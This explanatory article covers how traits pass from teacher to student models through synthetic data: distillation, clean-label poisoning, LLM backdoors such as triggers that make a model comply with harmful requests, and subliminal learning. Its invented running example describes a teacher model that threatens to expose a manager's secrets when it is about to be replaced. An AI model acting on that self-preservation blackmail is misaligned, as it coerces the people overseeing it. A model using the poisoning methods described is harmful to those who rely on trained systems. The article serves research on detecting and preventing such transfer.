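# Inherited Traits in Synthetic Data When Teacher and Student Share a Base Model

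## Synthetic data, base checkpoints and inherited traits

Synthetic data is text that one language model writes and a developer uses to train another. Often both models started from the same saved weights. The second model picks up the skill the developer wanted to pass on, but it can also pick up the first model's habits, preferences or harmful tendencies, sometimes from data in which a careful reader finds no sign of them.

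### From random weights to a base checkpoint

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant. The developer saves its weights as the base checkpoint, the starting point for later models.

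Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data consists of example prompts and answers. A shop might use 5,000 customer questions, each with a reply in the tone it wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the training rewards the good ones.

A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints and training data from which it descends. Olmo 3, a group of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Olmo 3 Base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. The team used this base to make Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before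 it answers; Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly; and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The lineage of Olmo 3 Think runs from the pretraining text through Olmo 3 Base to a set of fine-tuning examples, some of them synthetic.

For the larger Think model, the base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and all later stages took about nine days. Because the base takes so much longer to train, a developer has good reason to train one and fine-tune it many times, so many models share a base.

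### Why one model writes for another

Developers use synthetic data partly because human writing is limited. Pretraining consumes trillions of words, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the supply of human writing will become the main bottleneck to larger models. In fine-tuning, cost and time matter more. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), synthetic data is especially well established there because developers need large amounts of material for narrow purposes and human annotation is expensive or slow.

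A developer may also want to move a skill from one model to another. A large model that already has the skill can teach it to a small one. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by Thinking Machines, which runs a fine-tuning service, lists three advantages of small models: they can run locally, are easier to update, and cost less to use.

The model that writes or scores the training data is the teacher, and the model that learns from that data is the student. For example, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 project to train small models built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, so R1 was the teacher and the Qwen models were the students.

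A trait is a measurable behavioural tendency, such as a stated preference, a verbal habit or a readiness to blackmail in a test. It must be measurable because without a score nobody can tell whether it has passed from teacher to student. For example, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* studies a trait it calls date confusion. It uses 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents from 2026, and measures the share of responses that express doubt that the year is 2026. Unintended trait transfer occurs when a student acquires a trait from its teacher, by any route, without anyone intending it.

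### What the student receives from the teacher

Distillation is training a student model to match a teacher model's output. Methods differ in how much of that output the student receives and where the training text comes from.

If the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%, with the rest spread over other tokens. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, which here is most likely "Canberra". This is ordinary SFT with a model instead of a human writing the text. In soft-label distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, including those for "Sydney" and the other tokens. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls much the same distinction sequence-level and token-level, respectively. It traces the token-level form to a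 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean and the sequence-level form to Kim and Rush in 2016.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. If the student answers "Sydney", having given that word a probability of 60%, and the teacher gives it only 6%, the update makes "Sydney" less likely next time. The penalty depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities, here ln(0.06) − ln(0.60), or about −2.3. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that this method is used because a student would rarely produce the teacher's text on its own. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions that a novice never reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves.

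On-policy and soft-label distillation can go together. Some systems score only the token that the student happened to choose. Others compare the two models over the whole vocabulary, usually with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student(v) × [log p_student(v) − log p_teacher(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two models' next-token probabilities are identical. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an industrial-scale use of this version. DeepSeek first fine-tunes separate specialists from its base model for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distils more than ten teachers into one student. It uses full next-token probabilities because the single-token estimate often makes training unstable.

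In the on-policy method, the student generates the training text and the teacher influences training through its scores. Filtering only the text for inherited traits therefore leaves those scores unchecked.

Under any of these methods the developer can adjust all the weights or train a small addition to them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the standard formula. With different letters for the two small matrices, it reads

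W = W₀ + (α/r) × PQ

where W₀ is a frozen weight matrix, r is the rank, α sets the strength of the addition, P has only r columns and Q only r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains just 65,536. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains the appeal: training needs far less memory, the additions are easy to move between machines, and one server can hold many of them at once. On small and medium-sized SFT datasets a team need not give up any performance either, provided it gets a few details right. Rank also bears on inherited traits, though researchers disagree about how much.

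### A running example

In this invented example, a team fine-tunes its base checkpoint, B, into a teacher, T, that gives good answers to office and programming questions. During fine-tuning, T also acquires an unwanted trait that nobody notices. In test scenarios where a manager plans to replace it, T sometimes threatens to reveal the manager's secrets. The team has T answer 20,000 prompts and discards answers that are wrong, garbled or openly offensive. It then trains the original B on the remaining answers to produce a student, S.

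*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a real pipeline in which the teacher and student shared a base model. DeepSeek took a checkpoint descended from DeepSeek-V3-Base, had it write several answers to each prompt, and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, on subjects such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the whole collection. The filters selected for correctness and legibility, as developers normally want, but such filters can leave a teacher's traits untouched.

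Suppose that S, once trained, makes threats in 12 out of 100 test runs. This might have nothing to do with T, since B might have tended to make threats since pretraining, or something in the 20,000 prompts might have encouraged them. The team therefore needs a matched control student, trained identically but on data from a teacher without the trait. If the control makes threats in 4 out of 100 runs, the team estimates that T passed on the remaining 8 percentage points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) defines transfer as a student's score minus that of its matched control.

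### How closely teacher and student are related

In the running example, T and S both began as exact copies of B, so they are as closely related as two models can be without one descending from the other. The same is true of any two models fine-tuned from a single base checkpoint, and "same base" should refer only to such pairs.

People often confuse sharing a base checkpoint with a looser relation, in which two models come from the same recipe but start from different random weights. A developer can use the same architecture, data and training code twice and still get two networks with differently arranged weights. The networks may give similar answers, but a small change that has a certain side effect in one need not have it in the other. A model family, meaning the models one developer builds with a common recipe, may or may not share initial weights. Google DeepMind notes that Gemini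 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initialisations despite the shared name. The two sizes of Olmo 3 cannot be copies of one checkpoint either, since one has 7 billion weights and the other 32 billion.

Tang and colleagues use an intermediate case, in which small research models began from identical random weights but received their pretraining text in different orders. These models share an initialisation but not a base checkpoint. The distinction matters when a paper reports that "the same initialisation" is or is not necessary for a trait to pass from teacher to student.

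Teacher and student are most distantly related when they come from different families, where architecture, pretraining data and developer may all differ. Training a student on data from such a teacher is called cross-family distillation. A model's name is a poor guide to its family. *DeepSeek-R1* lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose weights come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose weights come from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both learned from the same DeepSeek data, but neither has DeepSeek's weights. A model's lineage includes the sources of both its weights and its data, and its name may record only one of them.

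### How a trait can travel

T's readiness to threaten people could reach S in several ways.

The trait may be visible in the data. Some of the 20,000 answers may contain actual threats, which S learns to imitate. A milder example is the growing use of goblin metaphors by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) links partly to the reuse of model-written answers in SFT. Searching such data for the word "goblin" will turn up these metaphors.

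The trait may also be present but faint. If a user asks how to handle a difficult supplier, T might say slightly too much about what the supplier would prefer to keep quiet. No single answer would alarm a reviewer, but a few thousand of them could still push S towards the trait. One of Google DeepMind's hypotheses for why filtering fails is that the data contains "very mild versions of the trait" that are hard to detect, and the student generalises from them to the stronger form.

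Alternatively, the data's content may be unrelated to the trait. T's answers might all be correct sorting functions or lists of numbers, and S might still become more threatening. This is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated with a teacher that favoured one animal and a student trained only on the teacher's number sequences.

These routes need different remedies. If the examples show the trait openly, the team can search the answers for them and delete them. If the examples are faint, deletion works only as well as the detector, so the team may do better to have another model rewrite the answers or write new ones. If the content is unrelated to the trait, closer reading will not help, and the team has to change the teacher, the form of the data or the way it trains S.

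If S makes threats after thorough filtering, the team can't tell from that result alone whether the cause is subliminal learning or faint traces that the filter missed. Tang and colleagues point out that ordinary prose, even after filtering, can carry a richer range of meaning than sequences of numbers can. An experiment with numbers therefore leaves less room for such traces and gives firmer evidence of subliminal learning than one with essays, though its data is less like what a company would really use.

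### Two questions about the pipeline

Security researchers already knew of an attack that uses harmless-looking training data, called clean-label poisoning. The attacker adds correctly labelled examples that change how a model treats one chosen input. The attack exploits a shared feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an input into the internal numbers used to produce the output. For example, an attacker who knows the extractor can craft a picture that any person would correctly label a dog but that, when used in training, makes an image classifier mistake one particular fish for a dog.

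As in the running example, the data passes inspection, and its effect depends on machinery that two parties share. Here, though, nobody on the team is attacking anyone, and nobody chose what S would inherit. This raises the question of what poisoning research can teach about a pipeline with no attacker. A more practical question is which of the team's possible measures, from recording where B and T came from to testing S before release, demonstrably make S safer.

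## Clean-label poisoning and the shared feature extractor

Research on clean-label poisoning began with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "fish". In the usual scenario, a company collects pictures from the web to train a classifier, and an attacker slips in a few of their own. Many earlier attacks relied on false labels, which a person checking the data could spot. A clean-label attacker leaves the labelling to the company, so there are no false labels to find.

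### The feature-collision objective

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out the method on which later work built. The attacker picks a target t, the picture that the finished classifier should get wrong, and a base b, an ordinary picture from the class into which the target should fall. To have a particular fish classified as a dog, the attacker takes the fish as t and any dog as b. The poison p is the picture x that minimises

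‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f is the feature extractor, meaning the whole network except its last layer. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target fish. The second is the squared pixel distance between x and the base, which keeps the poison looking like the dog. A larger β makes the poison look more like the dog but match the fish's features less closely. Both terms can be small at once because f is so complex that slight changes to the pixels can change its output a lot.

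A correct label does not prevent the attack, because the attack depends on it. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features alone, so two pictures with identical features get identical scores, whatever the weights. If training teaches the last layer to classify the poison as a dog, as its label requires, the layer will classify the fish as a dog too. In practice the features are close rather than identical, and the attack works if the boundary between the classes moves far enough to put both pictures on the dog side.

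Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poison. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the attack. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up partly explains the perfect score. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit all of the pictures, including the poison.

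### When training changes the extractor

The attack is much harder if the company retrains all the layers, because the extractor then changes too. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They used a single poison, a picture of a frog whose features matched those of an airplane, and the attack failed. The network altered its early layers as it learned to label the frog correctly, which moved the frog's features back among those of the other frogs and left the airplane's features among those of the other airplanes.

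The researchers then used 50 poisons, made from 50 different base pictures, and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This raised the success rate to about 60% for getting a bird classified as a dog. With airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for those the network had been least sure about. The poison had rotated the class boundary by an average of 23 degrees when the extractor was frozen, but when all layers were retrained, the boundary hardly moved and the target's features shifted towards the poisons' class instead.

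### Extractors the attacker has not seen

In these experiments the attacker knew the extractor's exact weights, which is realistic when a company builds on a published network. Otherwise the attack is harder because separately trained networks arrange their features differently, and a poison that lies next to the fish in one feature space may lie far from it in another.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made two changes to get around this. They designed the poisons against many substitute networks at once, in the hope that whatever worked on all of them would work on one more. They also dropped the requirement that each poison match the target. Their method, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

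f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + c₂f(p₂) + … + c_k f(p_k)

The weights c are never negative and add up to 1. Because the last layer is linear, its score for the target is the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. If it classifies every poison as "ship", it must also classify the target as "ship". The target can now lie anywhere in the region between the poisons, so the attack can tolerate more difference between networks.

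In their main test, Zhu and colleagues tried to get a particular frog classified as a ship by placing five poisoned ship pictures among 500 training pictures. They made the poisons using 18 substitute networks of six designs, then tested them on eight networks whose weights had not been used to make them. Two of the eight also had designs not found among the substitutes. Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more on most of the eight, while feature collision, given the same substitutes, never exceeded 50%. When the victim retrained all its layers, success dropped almost to zero. Surrounding the target at several depths of the network brought success back above 60% for designs that were among the substitutes. GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the substitutes, remained very difficult to attack.

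Convex Polytope tends to leave the target near the edge of the region, where a small difference between networks can push it out. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore fixes every weight at 1/k, which puts the target at the centre. With five poisons and a frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time on average over eight unseen networks, compared with 37.25% for Convex Polytope. The gap grew to as much as 27 percentage points when the victim retrained all layers.

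The attacker still had one large advantage in these tests, because the substitutes had been trained on the same pictures as the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues used separate training pictures for the substitutes and the extractor, both methods succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

### An attack without a collision

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, replaced feature collision with a direct search for small changes to training pictures that will make a network trained on them misclassify the target. Measuring the exact effect of each adjustment would take a full training run, so MetaPoison simulates only the next two training steps. It averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarts networks from new random weights, so that the poisons do not depend on the peculiarities of one network.

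When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker knew, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 (0.05%). Fine-tuning on these images pushed the target across the decision boundary even though their features did not match the target's or even lie among those of the target's class.

A known feature extractor makes clean-label poisoning much easier, but some attacks work without one. MetaPoison also worked on networks that started from random weights, which had no existing extractor to exploit. With 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network's design and the classes involved. Feature-collision poisons never succeeded in the researchers' comparison. MetaPoison's poisons transferred unevenly between designs. Those made on the ResNet20 network worked more than 70% of the time on two others,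 but those made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. On Google's commercial AutoML service, which hides its design and training settings from customers, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

### How fragile the attacks proved

The developers of each attack had chosen their own networks, pictures and training settings, which made the success rates hard to compare. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated the experiments with 100 trials each and randomly chosen targets. Close to its original set-up, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time. They then changed one condition at a time:

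- With a victim of a different design, success fell to 4%.
- When the classifier saw a mirror image of the target, it fell to 7%.
- With a more common training algorithm and routine variations of the training pictures, such as random cropping, it fell to 51%.

Some of the poisons were not clean, including a cat image that had become unrecognisable. When the researchers limited the change in each pixel to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, feature collision's success rate fell to 7%.

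Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a standard benchmark. The attacker gets the weights of one network and uses them to make the poisons. The victim freezes a feature extractor, which is either the attacker's network or one with a different architecture, and trains a new last layer on a small dataset. In the CIFAR-10 version, 1% of that dataset is poisoned.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, same extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen extractors | TinyImageNet, same extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen extractors |
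|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope (Zhu and colleagues) | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope (Aghakhani and colleagues) | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

The benchmark did not test a victim network with the same design as the attacker's but different weights. Aghakhani and colleagues added this case, using the CIFAR-10 poisons. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the original ResNet-18 network, 10% on a ResNet-18 with other weights, and 6–9% on four other designs. Sharing a design helped very little. The attack needed the same weights, which two networks can share only if one is a copy of the other or both come from the same checkpoint.

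An attacker who prepares poisons on several networks can succeed more often on unseen ones. In another of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, with 250 poisons among 2,500 pictures, feature collision from a single network succeeded 93% of the time on that network and 17% on unseen ones. With several networks, the success rates were 79% and 69%. The low transfer rates in the table therefore apply to an attacker who uses one network, and are not an upper limit for clean-label poisoning.

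Feature collision also leaves evidence in the feature space, where a poisoned picture of a ship sits among pictures of frogs even if it looks like an ordinary ship. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a filter that discards a training picture when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. In one setting, the filter removed virtually all of the five poisons, along with about 21 of the 495 clean pictures, and Bullseye Polytope's success fell to zero. The filter is less reliable when the poisons outnumber clean pictures of the target's class. It may also miss MetaPoison's pictures, which do not gather around the target.

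### Poisoning language models

An attacker can change an image's pixels imperceptibly, but readers can see a changed word. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that small, meaning-preserving edits are harder to design for language, so many clean-label attacks on text substitute synonyms or rewrite whole sentences. Much of this research concerns backdoors, in which a model misbehaves whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), clean-label backdoors are difficult mainly because the trigger must fit the original text without distorting it. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes them as generally weaker but stealthier than backdoors with false labels.

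The most influential recent result concerns poison that is not clean-label. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poison an attacker needs as models and datasets grow. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, half of them on about 20 tokens of text per weight and the rest on about 10 or 40. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and anyone who read one would notice the gibberish at once.

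Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough to backdoor models of every size, but 100 was not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

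Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already warned against measuring image poisoning as a percentage of the training data. When they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000 and kept 1% of it poisoned, the success rate of the Convex Polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%.

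An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that many websites routinely publish outsiders' material through open participation features, so the risk extends well beyond the few sources, such as Wikipedia, that earlier studies examined.

The figure of 250 documents applies only to the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. They did not establish whether these backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a model produce gibberish is far simpler than making it steal data, and that the largest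 model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The 250-document result makes poisoning of large models more plausible, but it does not establish how many documents an attacker would need to produce a complex behaviour.

The share of poisoned data still matters for other kinds of harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how poisoning without a trigger damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The relative increase in perplexity over a matched clean model was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are fitted constants that vary with model size and training length.

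### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can, counterintuitively, strengthen a poison. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got a genuine but obsolete one from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such names could make some models answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. In this case, the effect appeared in only 8.1% of answers to general questions from "Michael". When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for "Michael" but stayed low for other users.

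They suggest a simple explanation. In the original 600 examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so the data doesn't show which one goes with the old-fashioned answers. Training tends to link the answers to the request, so the effect seldom appears in other conversations. The clean examples pair the same request with modern answers, which leaves only the name to explain the old-fashioned ones. The model then uses the old-fashioned style in any conversation with Michael.

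The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, this time with false labels. The researchers added a white patch to 500 training images of digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then tested the patch on digits it had never appeared with in training. The classifier called 9.8% of these a 7. That rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data.

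These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data always included as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned examples with it. Their models probably had the necessary contrast from the start, so more clean data made little difference. The bird names are a difficult case for anyone checking a dataset. A reviewer who trained a model on the 600 examples alone would have found little wrong with it, and the 20,000 examples that made those 600 effective were harmless.

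## How traits pass through unrelated data

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker works out which examples will change the victim, but subliminal learning involves no such planning. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and again in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal generates number sequences.

### The number-sequence experiment

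Other researchers have since repeated the experiment many times with small variations. With cats as the animal, it runs as follows:

1. The researchers turn a model into the teacher by giving it a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. They show the teacher a few random numbers and ask it to continue the sequence without explanation.
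3. They discard every answer that breaks the requested format or contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They take a fresh copy of the original model and fine-tune it on the number prompts and the remaining answers. This copy is the student, and it never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names cats.

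Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 answers, then asked it each of 50 questions 100 times. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used 30,000 answers in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* and kept only lists of positive whole numbers below 1,000. The matched control student trains on numbers that the original model wrote without the instruction.

The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model named owls in 1.1% of its answers before training and in 30.7% on average after learning from an owl-loving teacher. The rate for whales rose from 0.6% to 48.1%, but the rate for cats rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 30 percentage points for whales. Research groups sometimes disagree about which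 models are susceptible. Hadley and Gultepe trained Llama 3.1 students that named the target animal almost every time, whereas Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

Harmful traits can pass through numbers too. When Liu and colleagues prompted the Qwen teacher to be malicious, 29.5% of the student's valid answers were misaligned, compared with none before training. Cloud and colleagues also transferred traits through computer code and written reasoning, and from teachers given the trait by fine-tuning instead of a prompt. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends these findings to learned capabilities and backdoors.

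Cloud and colleagues could not detect the trait in the data, either by asking other language models to judge the numbers or by putting many examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could identify the animal. Shuffling the numbers within each answer largely removed the effect, which suggests that their order matters. However, Tang and colleagues later found small models in which number frequencies alone accounted for much of the effect. Transfer also mostly failed when teacher and student were different models.

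### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this last result. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) rederive it in a few lines in *Learning Through Noise*. The teacher and student start from the same weights, w₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step, d, that reduces a trait loss, which measures how far its behaviour is from showing the trait. Its weights are now w₀ + d.

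Take any input x, on any subject. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the model's outputs on x for a small change in each weight, measured at w₀. The teacher's step has changed its outputs on x by about Jd. The student, still at w₀, now trains to match the teacher's outputs on x. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, the student's first step is

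s = η JᵀJd

where η is its learning rate. The inner product of two steps is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. Here it is

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The inner product is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and the student never steps away from the teacher. It is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on x unchanged. Because d reduced the trait loss, s also reduces it or leaves it unchanged, regardless of what x is about.

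The argument holds only if both steps are small enough for J to stay nearly constant and the two models start from identical weights. With different starting weights, the student would have a different J, and the inner product could have either sign. Training on sampled text instead of exact outputs makes each step noisier, but the result still holds on average if the teacher samples from its full probability distribution and nobody filters the samples.

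A model with two weights shows the effect in numbers. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. The trait input is (1, 0), and the teacher's step is d = (1, 0), which raises its output on the trait input from 0 to 1. On an unrelated input, x = (0.6, 0.8), the teacher's output is now 0.6 and the student's is still 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's step is

s = 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24)

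Its inner product with d is 0.18. The student's output on the trait input, which it has never seen, rises from 0 to 0.18. If the student keeps training on x alone, that output approaches 0.36. If it also trains on a second unrelated input, (0.8, −0.6), both weights converge to the teacher's, and the trait transfers completely.

A second student arranges its features differently. It represents x as (0.6, 0.8), like the teacher, but the trait input as (−0.8, 0.6). Training on x produces the same step as before, but the output on the trait input is now −0.8 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0. This student imitates the teacher on x as well as the first one did, but acquires none of the trait. If it had represented the trait input as (−1, 0), its output would have fallen to −0.18.

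The theorem fixes the direction of one step but not its size, and real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* tested longer training in a small image network and found that the alignment stayed positive throughout, though weak. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately, so a step can in principle point away from d even when the plain gradient step would not.

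Nor does the theorem quite fit the usual number experiment, where the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that this is a case of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The student's average loss is a constant plus

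D(teacher with the cat prompt ‖ student without it)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training therefore pushes the student to write numbers as if it had the cat prompt. A student could achieve this in many ways, and one of them is to change internally as the prompt would change it, which would affect its answers about animals as well.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data, no other system prompt predicts the numbers better than the one that produced them. They then used a computer search to find prompts that predicted the numbers well, and for Qwen it found one naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search also recovered the animal from some datasets that had not changed the student's preference, so the information was in the data but the student had not learned it. Adding extra tokens to the student's system prompt, or training only its table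 of token embeddings, then produced transfer in models that had shown none.

In the running example, T learned to make threats through fine-tuning, so the shared-start argument applies to it more directly than to a model prompted to love cats. But neither argument shows which numbers matter or what changes inside the student, and researchers have proposed several explanations for both.

### Entangled tokens

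One proposal is that certain numbers are tied to certain animals in the model's output layer. The model computes each token's probability by comparing its final internal state with a stored vector for that token. This state has a few thousand dimensions, but the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so the stored vectors can't all be independent. Raising the probability of one token therefore raises that of others whose vectors point in a similar direction, even if the tokens are unrelated.

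In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues call two tokens entangled when raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. In their account, a teacher that loves owls gives a higher probability to "owl" and therefore to "087", so "087" appears more often in its data. The student learns to favour "087", which also raises its probability of "owl".

They tested the link without any training by telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 23. The probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's own dataset than in the others. Since most entangled tokens are improbable, they also tried stopping the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The rate at which the owl preference transferred fell from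 60% to about 28%, so improbable tokens accounted for only part of the effect.

The prompting result concerns a number in a prompt, not a student trained on thousands of numbers. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four possible meanings of a "link" between an animal and a number: the two tokens' probabilities rise and fall together in the model's outputs, their stored vectors point in similar directions, the animal can be read from the model's internal state, or that state controls the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

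The strongest evidence against entanglement as the main explanation comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who removed the entangled tokens from the training data and found that the preference still transferred. Entanglement also doesn't explain why the student's preference makes sense in new contexts. If training only made the word "cat" more probable, the student should sometimes name it as its least favourite animal, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it never does. Zur and colleagues themselves leave open how entanglement would extend to prose, or to a trait such as deception that no single word expresses.

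### Tokens on which teachers differ

Schrodi and colleagues offered their own explanation, which *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) summarises and tests. Schrodi and colleagues gave several teachers different favourite animals and had each always write its most probable next token. The resulting datasets were nearly identical, differing only at scattered positions, where a teacher that loves cats might write 412 and one that loves dogs 418. These divergence tokens, as Schrodi and colleagues called them, make up roughly 5–10% of the data.

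A token that every teacher would have written contains little information about which teacher wrote it, so the transfer of the trait should depend on the divergence tokens. To test this, Schrodi and colleagues left the data intact but excluded the divergence tokens from the student's loss, so that the student learned nothing from them directly. This largely suppressed the transfer. Because the teachers always wrote the most probable token, the trait cannot be passing only through improbable tokens that random sampling occasionally produces.

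Weckbecker and colleagues found similar results in three other models, from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, testing three animals in each. They compared students trained only on divergence tokens with students trained only on other tokens, using little data for both. For most animals and models, this split separated strong transfer from weak transfer better than any of three methods that estimate each token's influence on the student.

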